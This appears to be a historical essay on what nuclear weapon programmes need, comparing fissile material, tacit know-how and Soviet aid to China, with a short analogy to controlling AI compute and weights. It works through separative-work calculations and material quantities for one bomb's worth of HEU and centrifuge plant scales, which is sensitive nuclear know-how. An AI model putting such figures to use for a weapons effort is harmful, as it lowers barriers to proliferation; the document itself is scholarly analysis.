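# Fissile material, know-how and outside help as barriers to nuclear proliferation: Soviet assistance to China and what it suggests for AI

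## What a nuclear weapon programme needs

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from the nuclei of atoms rather than from a chemical explosive. The United States tested the first one in July 1945. The Soviet Union followed in 1949, then the United Kingdom and France, and in October 1964 China became the fifth country to test one. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Proliferation is the spread of these weapons to more countries, and governments have tried to limit it since the 1940s.

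Nuclear weapons have spread less than most people expected. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, pointed out in the magazine Asterisk in 2023 that virtually every other invention from the bomb's era has spread throughout the world, including jet engines, microwave ovens, radar and electronic computers. He thinks the bomb is an exception mainly because most governments weighed its benefits against its drawbacks and decided not to build one. But the drawbacks depend on what a programme requires, and on how much of that a state can make, learn or obtain from someone else.

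### Fission and fissile material

When a neutron (one of the particles that make up atomic nuclei) strikes a heavy nucleus such as that of uranium, the nucleus may split in two, a process called fission. Fission releases energy and two or three neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If on average at least one of them does so, the process keeps itself going and is called a chain reaction. A nuclear power station holds the reaction at a steady level, while in a bomb each round of fissions sets off a larger one. The bomb releases its energy in about a millionth of a second.

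In discussions of weapons, fissile material means material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, which very few materials can do. Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are varieties of an element whose nuclei differ in mass. More than 99% of it is uranium-238, which stops the reaction by absorbing many of the neutrons without splitting. Only 0.7% is uranium-235, which splits readily. In practice, fissile material is either highly enriched uranium (HEU), which contains far more uranium-235 than natural uranium does, or plutonium, a metal that hardly exists in nature. In U.S. law, *22 U.S.C. § 6324* sets the threshold for HEU at 20% uranium-235. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90% uranium-235.

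The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, uses the same threshold. It classes HEU and plutonium as direct-use material. Natural and low-enriched uranium are indirect-use material, since a state would first have to enrich them further or put them through a reactor. For each material the agency also sets a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that a state could make one bomb. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium, 10 tonnes for natural uranium and, for HEU, an amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. These figures allow for losses in processing, and the agency warns against confusing them with the physical minimum for a chain reaction. They still give an idea of the scale of the task, since a state has to turn tonnes of natural uranium into kilograms of HEU or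 plutonium.

### Two routes to the material

Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 are the same element and behave alike in chemical reactions, so ordinary chemical processes cannot separate them. A plant has to use their difference in mass, which is only a little over 1%. China's plant at Lanzhou used gaseous diffusion, in which pumps push a gas containing uranium against porous barriers. Molecules that carry the lighter isotope pass through slightly more often than the rest. A single passage hardly changes the mixture, so a diffusion plant repeats the step many times, with pumps, barriers and cooling at every stage and a very large supply of electricity. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units.

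The plutonium route uses uranium-238, the isotope that an enrichment plant discards. Inside a nuclear reactor, some uranium-238 nuclei absorb a neutron and change into plutonium over several days. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can separate it from uranium, a process called reprocessing. This is simpler in principle than separating isotopes, but the used fuel is so radioactive that workers have to handle it by remote control behind thick shielding. The state must also build and run a reactor to produce that fuel in the first place.

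Neither route is clearly easier, and a government that can afford both may start on both. The United States did so during the Second World War, as did China in the late 1950s, with the uranium plant at Lanzhou and a plutonium reactor at Jiuquan. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Chinese Nuclear Program* (2018), Chinese officials shut down the unfinished plutonium plant after the Soviet scientists left, and the first Chinese bombs used HEU from Lanzhou. Jiuquan produced its first weapons-grade plutonium only in September 1968, almost four years after China's first test.

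### The stages of a programme

| Stage | What happens | What it mainly demands |
|---|---|---|
| Ore | Geologists find uranium, miners extract it and mills concentrate it | Heavy industry, once the geologists have found a deposit |
| Conversion | A chemical plant turns the concentrate into a form suitable for enrichment | Heavy industry |
| Enrichment, or reactor and reprocessing | Large plants produce HEU or plutonium | Heavy industry on the largest scale, and trained operators |
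| Design | Physicists and engineers work out how the weapon will function | People, with computing and laboratories |
| Manufacture | Specialists in metals, explosives and electronics make and assemble the parts | Skilled people in fairly small workshops |
| Test | A team explodes a device at a remote site and measures the result | People, instruments and a site |
| Delivery | Engineers fit the weapon to an aircraft or a missile | Heavy industry for missiles, much less if the state already has bombers |

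The nuclear transport body WNTI defines conversion as the chemical process that turns uranium oxide into uranium hexafluoride, the gas fed into an enrichment plant. A state that relies on plutonium alone can run its reactor on natural uranium, so at this stage it needs a fuel factory instead of a conversion plant.

The table lists the stages in the order the material passes through them, but some of the work can overlap. Designers can work while builders are still putting up the plants, and missile engineers can work alongside both. The first test has to wait for whichever branch finishes last. For example, it needs both HEU from the enrichment plant and a workable design. The most expensive stage need not be the one that causes the delay, although cost and delay often go together.

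A civilian nuclear programme provides only part of what a weapon programme needs. In *Between Aid and Restriction*, the historians Shen and Xia (2012) write that a state with peaceful nuclear research must still master isotope separation or fuel reprocessing, depending on its route to a bomb, and then the complex process of detonation. According to them, the United States and the Soviet Union needed five to seven years for a comparable change.

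Material and design also affect each other. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, recounts two episodes from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first bombs. The designers had planned to use the same method of assembly for uranium and plutonium, but found that it would not work with plutonium. They had to develop another method, and remained unsure of it until they tested it. They used the uranium bomb without testing it, because the plants could not supply enough uranium-235 for another one before January 1946.

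### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Dennis begins his article with a list of prerequisites that he calls incomplete: enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists and chemists, computing power, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, a test site, and institutions able to manage a very large construction project. He then adds experience of doing the work, which such lists usually omit.

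People can write down explicit knowledge and pass it on in documents, but they learn tacit knowledge by practice and pass it on mainly by working with others. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist in Britain, who summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". Amateur radio, a popular hobby in the United States between the wars, shows the difference. The circuit diagram for a home-built radio is explicit knowledge, and anyone who can read it can copy it. But hobbyists learn how to solder a joint that holds, or work out which valve has failed, at the bench, preferably next to somebody who has done it before. Dennis notes that many American experimental physicists of the 1930s had grown up with this hobby, and so came to the laboratory with practical skills that no physics course had taught them.

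The history of the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, suggests that laboratories often need experienced people as well as documents. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley invented the cyclotron and published many papers about it, but builders elsewhere often failed until someone from Berkeley joined them. When the physicist Merle Tuve decided to build one in Washington, he brought in a Berkeley graduate to be sure of success.

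However, a skill does not stay tacit for ever. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. At first, a laboratory depended on the one technician with "golden hands" who could make the reaction work. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into a machine, so a new user now needs only to learn to operate it. The amount of tacit knowledge a task requires therefore depends on when it is attempted and what equipment is for sale.

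Weapon programmes draw on know-how of three sorts, and different people hold each of them.

A small group can design a nuclear weapon. According to Dennis, even at the height of the Cold War the United States had only about 50 people with the full judgement of an experienced designer, and its laboratories needed roughly ten years to train one. These figures probably overstate the expertise needed for a first, simple bomb, because the United States was by then refining an advanced arsenal, and the Manhattan Project's designers had no experience of weapons when they began.

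Running the plants takes many more people. Operators of an enrichment plant must keep a long chain of machines running for months, notice faults from small signs and fix them without losing the product. Operators of a reprocessing plant need the same alertness, but they cannot go near the material. The machinists who shape the metal and the technicians who assemble the weapon have their own skills, which Dennis considers no less essential than the designers'.

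Project management is another necessary skill, and it is easy to overlook. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had previously built the Pentagon. Dennis thinks this made him a good choice because he knew how to assemble staff and materials across a continent. The project also needed political skill. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, went through three committees of the National Academy of Sciences before he asked President Roosevelt to approve a full-scale effort to find out whether a bomb was possible.

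Foreign help may meet one of these needs without meeting the others. Weapon blueprints, for example, are a good deal of help to a designer but very little to someone running a plant that makes fissile material.

### Which shortage delays a state most?

Suppose a government has decided to build a bomb but lacks fissile material, the knowledge to make and use it, and outside help. Which of these shortages delays the government most?

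Robichaud writes that for nuclear weapons "the limiting factor is highly enriched uranium and plutonium". Dennis stresses knowledge, but he thinks a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a programme. He expects the programme to fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer. The two positions are compatible, since Robichaud is looking for the point where controls can be most effective, and Dennis is describing a source of delay without saying how many years it adds. They may also disagree partly because they classify the same problem differently. A state that cannot get its enrichment plant to work is short of material, and the reason may well be that nobody there knows how to run the plant.

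Outside help is a way of obtaining fissile material and know-how rather than a third ingredient. It can take the form of material, equipment, documents or experienced people, and its value depends on which of these the state could not have produced itself as quickly.

China is a good case for studying outside help because it received a great deal and then lost it partway through. Historians still disagree about the result. Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without its nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) instead emphasises the break, which it says put the Chinese programme on a successful course that would have been unlikely if China had kept relying on Moscow. Both are judgements about what would have happened otherwise, and both could be right if the help was indispensable at the start but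 dependence on it would have done harm later.

### The Chinese case in outline

The dates in this paragraph come from Shen and Xia. On 15 January 1955 China's Communist Party leadership under Mao Zedong approved a plan for a nuclear weapon programme. On 15 October 1957 China and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on new defence technology (the 1957 accord). The Soviet Union promised weapons-related help, including a teaching model, which was a sample atomic bomb with drawings. In a letter of 20 June 1959 the Soviet leadership said it would withhold the model. It cited the Geneva talks on a nuclear test ban and argued that the delay would not harm China, which would need at least two more years to produce fissile material and could not use the design data before then. The last Soviet nuclear specialists had left China by 23 August 1960. China exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October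 1964, nine years and nine months after approving the plan and a little over four years after the specialists left.

People who want to limit the spread of dangerous AI capabilities study such cases because they must similarly decide whether to control the computing power AI developers need (compute), the files that make up a finished model (its weights), or the know-how of the people who build it. Robichaud suggested in 2023 that compute is most likely the limiting factor for AI, as highly enriched uranium and plutonium are for the bomb, but warned that analogies between the two technologies can quickly break down.

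## What production and cost records show about fissile material

The Manhattan Project's site-by-site accounts allow a first test of Robichaud's view that fissile material is the limiting factor for nuclear weapons. The project had spent $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, or about $30 billion in 2012 prices. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks this total down by site, using figures from the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein 2013) uses the same history to divide each site's spending between plant and operations.

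| Site or item | Purpose | Cost at the time ($ million) | Share of total | Part of the cost that went on plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-25, Oak Ridge | Enrichment by gaseous diffusion | 512 | 27% | 89% |
| Y-12, Oak Ridge | Enrichment by electromagnetic separation | 478 | 25% | 63% |
| S-50, Oak Ridge | Enrichment by thermal diffusion | 16 | 1% | 68% |
| Rest of Oak Ridge | Headquarters, utilities, laboratories | 183 | 10% | 62% |
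| Hanford | Plutonium production | 390 | 21% | 87% |
| Special operating materials | Mostly uranium, also graphite and fluorine | 103 | 5% | 20% |
| Los Alamos | Weapon design | 74 | 4% | 50% |
| Everything else | Other research, overhead, heavy water | 134 | 7% | 76% |
| Total | | 1,890 | 100% | 73% |

Wellerstein estimates that about 80% of the Manhattan Project's spending went on plants for fissile material. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, received 4%. The gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge alone cost almost seven times as much as Los Alamos.

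Wellerstein guesses that "plant", which Hewlett and Anderson do not define, means construction and other one-off costs, and that "operations" means wages, electricity and the like. If he is right, nearly three quarters of the budget paid for building an industry that could go on making bombs, and only about a quarter for running it during the war. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that there would have been no bomb without scientists, but that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". Wellerstein explains Germany's failure similarly. German scientists were not too far behind in their understanding, but Germany never came close to turning it into industrial production.

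The American cost shares do not predict those of other countries. The United States was in a hurry and did not know which method would work best, so it paid for three methods of enrichment and a plutonium route at the same time. It also built heavy water plants in case graphite proved unsuitable for the Hanford reactors. A government that knew in advance which method worked could have saved a good part of this money. The accounts also leave out most of the cost of delivery, since the Army Air Forces paid for the bombers.

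Chinese planners also expected the enrichment plant to be the expensive part. *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile* (Zhang, 2017) reports that the delegation that went to Moscow in April 1956 did not at first ask for one, because it would need a huge investment and a great deal of electricity. The delegates changed their minds during the talks because they decided that China needed a complete fuel cycle and recalled reading about a small American plant that had cost about $500 million, which they thought China could afford. A financial crisis later that year led Beijing to reconsider, and in March 1957 it decided to keep the project but make the plant much smaller.

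China's timetable also suggests that producing fissile material took most of the time. Construction at Lanzhou began in spring 1958, and the plant produced its first 90% enriched uranium almost six years later, on 14 January 1964. China tested its first bomb nine months after that. Design work continued during those six years, so the dates do not prove that China had a usable design before it had the uranium, but they do show that any remaining design work delayed the test by nine months at most.

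### How much work enrichment takes

Engineers use this formula to work out how many separative work units (SWU) a given amount of enrichment takes:

separative work = P·V(xp) + W·V(xw) − F·V(xf), where V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln(x/(1 − x))

P, W and F are the masses, in kilograms, of the enriched product, the waste (called "tails") and the feed, which is the uranium that goes into the plant. xp, xw and xf are the fractions of uranium-235 in each, so 90% is written as 0.90, and ln is the natural logarithm. V(x) measures how well sorted a mixture is. It is zero when the two isotopes are present in equal amounts and rises as the mixture approaches either pure isotope. The formula adds the sorting in the product and the waste, then subtracts the sorting already present in the feed. The result is in kilograms, and one kilogram of separative work is one SWU, according to Eurostat's *Glossary:Separative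 work unit (SWU)* (2021).

Suppose a plant makes 1 kg of uranium at 90% from natural uranium (more exactly 0.711% uranium-235) and leaves 0.3% in the waste. No uranium disappears in the process, so the feed must equal the product plus the waste, and the same is true of the uranium-235 in them. That gives F = (0.90 − 0.003)/(0.00711 − 0.003), or about 218 kg of natural uranium, and 217 kg of waste. V is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the feed. The work is then:

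1 × 1.758 + 217.2 × 5.771 − 218.2 × 4.869 ≈ 193 SWU

One significant quantity of highly enriched uranium contains 25 kg of uranium-235. At 90% enrichment, that is 27.8 kg of uranium, and producing it takes about 5,400 separative work units (SWU) and 6 tonnes of natural uranium.

The operator can choose how much uranium-235 to leave in the waste. With 0.5% in the waste instead of 0.3%, producing a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90% takes only about 154 SWU, but the plant needs almost twice as much natural uranium. A state with plenty of uranium and a small plant might prefer the higher level, and the choice affects the estimates for Lanzhou below.

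### Why reactor fuel is most of the way to weapons-grade

The early part of enrichment takes most of the work. Power reactors typically run on uranium enriched to between 4% and 5%. In the example above, the plant has done about two thirds of the 193 SWU by the time the uranium reaches 4%. The share rises to about three quarters if enriching the 4% material further leaves waste as rich as natural uranium, which the plant sends back to the start as feed. The physicist Holdren calculates a share of 71% in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, using 5% fuel and rounding natural uranium to 0.7%.

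Enriching uranium from 0.7% to 4% takes more work than enriching it from 4% to 90%, because the plant has to process much more material at the start. To produce 1 kg at 90%, it must process 218 kg of natural uranium, but only about 24 kg of uranium at 4%, since most of the unwanted uranium-238 has been removed by then.

A civilian enrichment plant or a stock of reactor fuel therefore brings a country much closer to a bomb than its purpose suggests. Holdren calculates that one large power reactor needs about 146,000 SWU a year. The same work would produce about 27 significant quantities of HEU. Before the American strikes of June 2025, Iran had an estimated enrichment capacity of 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year, too little to fuel its single power reactor but plenty for a weapon programme.

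A centrifuge plant that makes reactor fuel has to be modified before it can produce weapons-grade uranium. *The gas centrifuge and the nonproliferation of nuclear weapons*, a conference paper, warns that operators can make those changes in a comparatively short time. Whether such a plant is put to military use then depends mostly on the owner's intentions and the IAEA's inspections.

### How much Lanzhou could produce

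China has not published Lanzhou's early output. Zhang's *Reassessing China's Military Inventory of Highly Enriched Uranium* assumes about 20,000 SWU a year for 1964 and 1965, while his 2017 report uses about 25,000. Both figures come from a 1971 estimate by the Manhattan Project physicist Ralph Lapp, who judged from experience at Oak Ridge that Lanzhou had started by producing about 136 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year. To convert this to separative work, Zhang assumed 0.5% uranium-235 in the waste for the lower figure and 0.4% for the higher one. The difference therefore comes from that assumption, not from new evidence of a larger plant.

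At 5,400 SWU per significant quantity, 20,000 SWU a year is enough for just under four significant quantities, or closer to five if the waste contained 0.5% uranium-235. The plant behind China's first bomb was tiny by the standards of the nuclear power industry and would meet only about a seventh of the needs of one large modern reactor. Centrifuge plants have since replaced the diffusion plant at Lanzhou, and the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *China started operation of two new enrichment plants in 2023* (2023) puts the site's total capacity at about 4.4 million SWU a year, about 220 times the 1964 estimate.

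The plant was large enough to photograph from the air, and in July 1963 the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency used the photographs to estimate its capacity from the roof area, the size of the cooling towers, and the nearby power station and transformers. The agency expected China to double the size of the building and thought the enlarged plant could produce 1,200 to 1,500 kg of weapons-grade material a year. China never enlarged the building, and the forecast was about ten times Lapp's later estimate of the plant's initial output.

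According to Zhang, American officials also assumed that the existing building was too small to produce weapons-grade uranium. They were surprised when air samples showed that China's first bomb had used uranium. The United States knew where to look because the plant was visible, but it did not know how much uranium China would have or when.

### From diffusion plants to centrifuges

Most enrichment plants now use gas centrifuges, which separate the isotopes by spinning uranium gas at high speed. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014), a nuclear scientist at MIT, argues that this technology has removed much of the old barrier to proliferation. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes his comparison with the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, which employed some 12,000 people at its wartime peak and covered 44 acres under one roof. By the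 1960s, Kemp writes, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that would enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the Oak Ridge plant had a much larger capacity. Electricity use per SWU is a fairer measure. Zhang gives about 2,500 kilowatt-hours for a modern diffusion plant, roughly 17 to 25 times the 100 to 150 that Holdren gives for modern commercial centrifuges. Producing the 5,400 SWU for one significant quantity over a year would take a steady supply of about 1.5 megawatts with diffusion but less than 0.1 megawatts with centrifuges, so Kemp's single generator is plausible.

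Some figures for wartime Oak Ridge's electricity use are less reliable. According to one popular account, it used a seventh of all US electricity. Wellerstein thinks this is far too high and cites records found by the physicist Cameron Reed, which suggest about 0.9%. Kemp says the diffusion plant alone used nearly three times as much as Detroit. If Reed's figure is right, Detroit, a centre of heavy industry with more than 1% of the population, would have used only about 0.3% of the country's electricity, so Kemp's comparison may also be too high.

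Smaller and cheaper plants weaken the barrier because more governments can afford them and other countries are less likely to notice them in time to put pressure on the owner or cut off supplies. American analysts studied Lanzhou by examining its roof, cooling towers and power supply, but these features need not be large enough to stand out at a small centrifuge plant. The abstract of Kemp's article calls detecting a secret centrifuge programme "enormously difficult".

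In *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) still described producing fissile material as the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon. This is consistent with Kemp's later article, because enrichment can remain the hardest step even after it becomes easy enough for many countries to manage.

For the article, Kemp studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. He told MIT News he had found that the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, and that more than a dozen countries had developed centrifuges independently.

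However, most of those countries did not go on to build weapons. Kemp mentions Italy and Sweden, and thinks most governments valued good relations with countries such as the United States more than a bomb. Robichaud recounts in Asterisk that U.S. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara warned President Kennedy in 1963 that many more countries could go nuclear as the cost fell by a factor of two to five. On Kemp's figures, the cost of a minimal enrichment plant has fallen at least that far, but only nine countries have the bomb. This fits Robichaud's view that most governments chose not to build it.

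### The know-how inside the plants

The largest expense in one country's bomb program is not necessarily what would have stopped another country. Los Alamos was cheap partly because salaries cost much less than factories, and partly because universities had trained its physicists before the project began. A country without such people could not have obtained them by setting aside 4% of its bomb program's budget.

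The accounts also list spending by site, so they don't show separately the know-how that went into the plants. The work of the chemists and engineers who made gaseous diffusion practical on an industrial scale may be included in the table under the cost of K-25. Wellerstein identifies "the really hard stuff" as the chemistry, the metallurgy, the engineering know-how and the construction of the production plants, and points out that the American government left all of this out of its official accounts. The Smyth Report, the government's published history of the project, dealt mostly with physics, which physicists in other countries largely knew already. The officials who decided what to keep secret evidently thought knowing how to build the plants was worth protecting.

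China's experience at Lanzhou suggests that operators' inexperience could limit a plant's output. Zhang estimates that Lanzhou was designed for about 100,000 SWU a year, inferring this from the capacity of the centrifuge plant that later replaced it. If his estimates of the design capacity and initial output are both right, the plant started at about a quarter of its design capacity, and it did not reach that capacity until 1975. Lapp thought that output might have doubled by 1966 simply because the operators were gaining experience. Better separation membranes and other new equipment later raised capacity to about 250,000 SWU a year, so operating skill explains only part of the improvement.

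The plutonium reactor at Jiuquan had a harder start. It began operating in October 1966, but accidents were frequent in the early years, and in January 1969 some of its fuel melted. Workers took more than 20 hours to deal with this under high radiation. The reactor did not reach its design power until 1975.

Even so, China tested a bomb while Lanzhou was probably running far below its design capacity. China lost a good deal of uranium in the following years because its operators were inexperienced, but their inexperience did not prevent the first test. A programme needs enough skill to keep the plant running, and its operators can learn to run it well later.

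Some governments may not know how to run a research and development programme, which Kemp told MIT News is the hard part that remains. He gave Libya, and possibly Iraq, as examples of states whose own political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions seem to have held the work back. Such a country could buy equipment and still fail to produce fissile material.

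## What experiments and designers' testimony show about know-how

Experiments and designers' testimony give more direct evidence of know-how than budgets and output figures, which reflect it only indirectly, for instance when a plant runs below its capacity. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked newcomers to design a bomb from published literature, and it judged that they had succeeded. In a study published in 1995, experienced designers told two sociologists that a good part of their skill could not be written down. These findings are compatible because designing a bomb on paper is a different task from producing a reliable weapon.

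### The Nth Country Experiment

After France tested a bomb in 1960, American analysts began to worry about the "Nth country", any of an unknown number of states that might follow. In spring 1964, a few months before China's first test, the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California started a project to learn whether such a country could design a weapon without secret information. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified American documents, has collected what the government has released about the project.

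Livermore began the experiment with David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished doctorates in physics. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966 for a regular job at the laboratory. They had to design a weapon that would give a small nation "a significant effect on their foreign relations" even if built in small numbers, according to project papers quoted in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*.

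They could use the open literature, Livermore's computers and unclassified technical support, but had to avoid classified information. A committee of laboratory staff supervised them, and all communication with it was in writing. James Frank, the experienced weapon designer who edited the final report, explained that a raised eyebrow or a look of surprise could have given something away. An appendix to the report nonetheless discusses possible security leaks at the laboratory and in the open literature. Government reviewers removed the details before releasing it, so outsiders can't judge whether any leaks mattered.

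Livermore expected the work to take a year. The physicists had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and a final draft report in December 1966, after three person-years. A "hypothetical test" followed in April 1967. Frank later told them that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", and the explosion would have been roughly the same order as Hiroshima's. A State Department announcement described the result as a workable design by three physicists working part-time.

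The three years the group took could overstate the time a simple design needs. The group chose a plutonium weapon and acknowledged they could have finished a simpler uranium design much sooner. They thought plutonium offered more room for later development and found it the more interesting problem. Two reviewers of the project, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, observed that this was a natural choice for a scientist, but a government might care more about quick results.

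However, few countries in 1964 could easily have found such a team. The physicists were ignorant of weapons, and Nautilus describes them as chosen for that reason, but Frank placed all three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. Asked whether any three physicists could have done it, he suggested not. Unlike the wartime designers at Los Alamos, the three also knew that a bomb was possible and could read twenty years of later publications on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors.

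The experiment produced only a paper design. The three physicists assumed that their imaginary country had the plutonium, explosives plants and workshops, which they could not have supplied themselves. A cost appendix listed plutonium production as the main expense, with a typical reactor and its processing plants estimated at $60 million, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and the salaries of several hundred people.

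Nobody built the device either, so the verdict rests on the opinion of Livermore's own experts. The designers considered it credible without a test, but saw no way to say the same of a thermonuclear weapon (a hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission bomb to set off a much larger explosion). A government without experienced designers would have had nobody to confirm that the drawings were sound, so it would have had to trust its newcomers or carry out a test.

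### What designers said about their work

For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the University of Edinburgh sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories, both designers and computing experts who supported them. The interviews dealt only with unclassified matters, so they covered how designers work rather than the features of any particular weapon. MacKenzie reprinted the study with light editing in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

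By the late 1980s designers relied on computer programs of between 100,000 and a million lines, but they said these had not replaced personal skill. Every program contained approximations, and designers had to decide which to trust for a given weapon. Nuclear tests provided a check, but they were expensive and few, and a measured result could agree with a prediction for the wrong reasons. Designers called their skill "judgement", a feel for what would work that they had built up over years of comparing calculations with tests. One designer tried to write it all down in a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic".

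A new designer needed about five years just to become useful. Younger designers took their results to senior colleagues, who reviewed them severely. One interviewee put the number of good American designers at about fifty in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another thought there were about seventy. Dennis's figure of fifty for the height of the Cold War therefore looks too low for the peak years, but the profession was very small by any of these counts.

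Manufacture also depended on experience. Parts arrived from the factories with small nicks and scratches, and designers had to decide which ones mattered. In the late 1980s Livermore handled 150 to 200 requests for such decisions a month for each weapon system. Documents never specified everything, and production workers learned to fill the gaps, so a weapon made later from the same drawings could differ from the original if suppliers had closed, materials had changed or new people were doing the work.

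Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, argues that tacit knowledge lies in the dealings between groups. The scratched parts fit his view. The factory could see the scratch and the designer could say whether it mattered, so neither could settle the question alone. If he is right, one experienced designer hired by another state would be less useful there without the colleagues and factories they had developed their skill with.

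MacKenzie and Spinardi give good reasons to discount some of this testimony. Many of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and arguing that computers could not replace tests helped their case. They were also an elite whose jobs were under threat, so they had an interest in describing those jobs as irreplaceable. More importantly, they worked on advanced weapons in which a slight change could cause a failure. Larger and more basic designs, like that of the Nth Country physicists, are less sensitive to such changes, so the role of judgement in them is more open to dispute.

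### What happened when others tried to repeat the work

MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore also looked at history. If documents alone were enough, a programme that had them should have found the work much easier than the Americans did.

The wartime physicists expected designing the bomb to be easy. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought that three experienced people, with perhaps three younger ones, could solve the theoretical problems. The first plans for Los Alamos called for about forty scientists and assistants. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000. Some of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium there, but most came from engineering tasks that had looked simple in advance.

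Oppenheimer's estimate is close to the size of the Livermore team of the 1960s, and for a theoretical design it was not a bad one. Turning a design into a device took far more people, in other countries as well as in the United States:

| Programme | Work began | First test | Design knowledge from an earlier programme | People working on the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | None | About 3,000 technical staff at Los Alamos |
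| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | A detailed description and diagram from a spy | 70 requested at first, many times that number needed |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and a manual they wrote from memory | More than 1,000 by early 1952 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | None known | More than 750 in 1957, and three times as many two years later |

*Source: MacKenzie.*

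The Soviet Union tried to copy the American plutonium bomb from documents supplied by Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for Moscow. When Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, requested 70 people, officials asked why he needed so many. According to Khariton, his team still had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. The team had the most trouble with engineering, and the project had to bring in an experienced mechanical engineer as Khariton's deputy.

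Besides information, Britain had people, including Fuchs, whom the British did not yet know to be a spy. More than twenty members of its wartime mission had worked in different parts of Los Alamos. They could describe the bomb's components and principle clearly, but often did not know how the Americans had made the parts. The British also changed the design, partly because they thought it unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a fully assembled weapon, and they were still solving problems in the last months before the test.

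Neither the Soviet Union nor Britain built a bomb faster than the United States had. Dennis treats this as a sign that both had to reinvent American skills, but the dates alone can't support that conclusion. Both countries also had to build an industry to produce plutonium, in the Soviet case after a devastating war. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article about their research, Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that creating it took a massive effort. Britain also put fewer resources into fissile material, and other government bodies were reluctant to release skilled staff. Staffing figures are better evidence than the dates because the British and French ones separate weapon work from the production of fissile material.

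Livermore's early history seems at first to be a stronger case. The laboratory opened in September 1952 as a second American centre for weapon design, and its cleared staff could read whatever Los Alamos had written. Its first two tests, in March and April 1953, both failed, and one left the tower that had held the device still standing. The laboratory's first hydrogen bomb test, in 1954, released less than a tenth of the expected energy, and Livermore had no success until March 1955.

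But Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos, and it was trying out an unfamiliar material. Its failures show what can go wrong when people attempt something new without experience, but they are much weaker evidence about how a beginner would do with a conservative design. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that the first tests of the other countries that had exploded a bomb by 1995 all seem to have worked, and they accept this as evidence against their own view. Beginners could apparently make up for a lack of judgement with caution, large teams and long preparation.

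### Whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented

MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that nuclear weapons could, in a qualified sense, be "uninvented". If nobody trained new designers for perhaps two generations during a long period of disarmament, the old designers' tacit knowledge would die with them, though the textbooks would survive. A government that wanted the bomb again could start from existing documents, but it could not simply copy a weapon from them. It would have to go through something like the original process of invention.

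Some of this loss was already under way among states that kept their weapons. The United States has maintained its arsenal without nuclear testing since 1992. Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* quotes Linton Brooks, then head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the American weapons laboratories. He said that the people still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to deployment "could all be carried in one bus". Most of them could have retired the next day. Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who has studied the laboratories, described them trying to train a new generation to look after devices that it could not test. Even a new glue in an ageing weapon could worry the design teams.

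The best-known example of lost production skill is a classified material code-named Fogbank. The United States had made it in the 1980s and needed more of it to refurbish a submarine-launched warhead. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office reported that the NNSA no longer knew how to make it, because the agency had kept few records of the process and almost all the staff with the expertise had retired or left. Recovering the process delayed the refurbishment by about a year and cost an extra $69 million.

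The Fogbank case supports MacKenzie and Spinardi on an important point, since the institution that had invented the process could not repeat it about two decades later. But the NNSA, which had laboratories, money and existing warheads to work with, did solve the problem, which shows that a rich and determined government can recover lost know-how. Fogbank was also part of an advanced weapon, so losing the ability to make it would not have prevented anyone from making a simple one.

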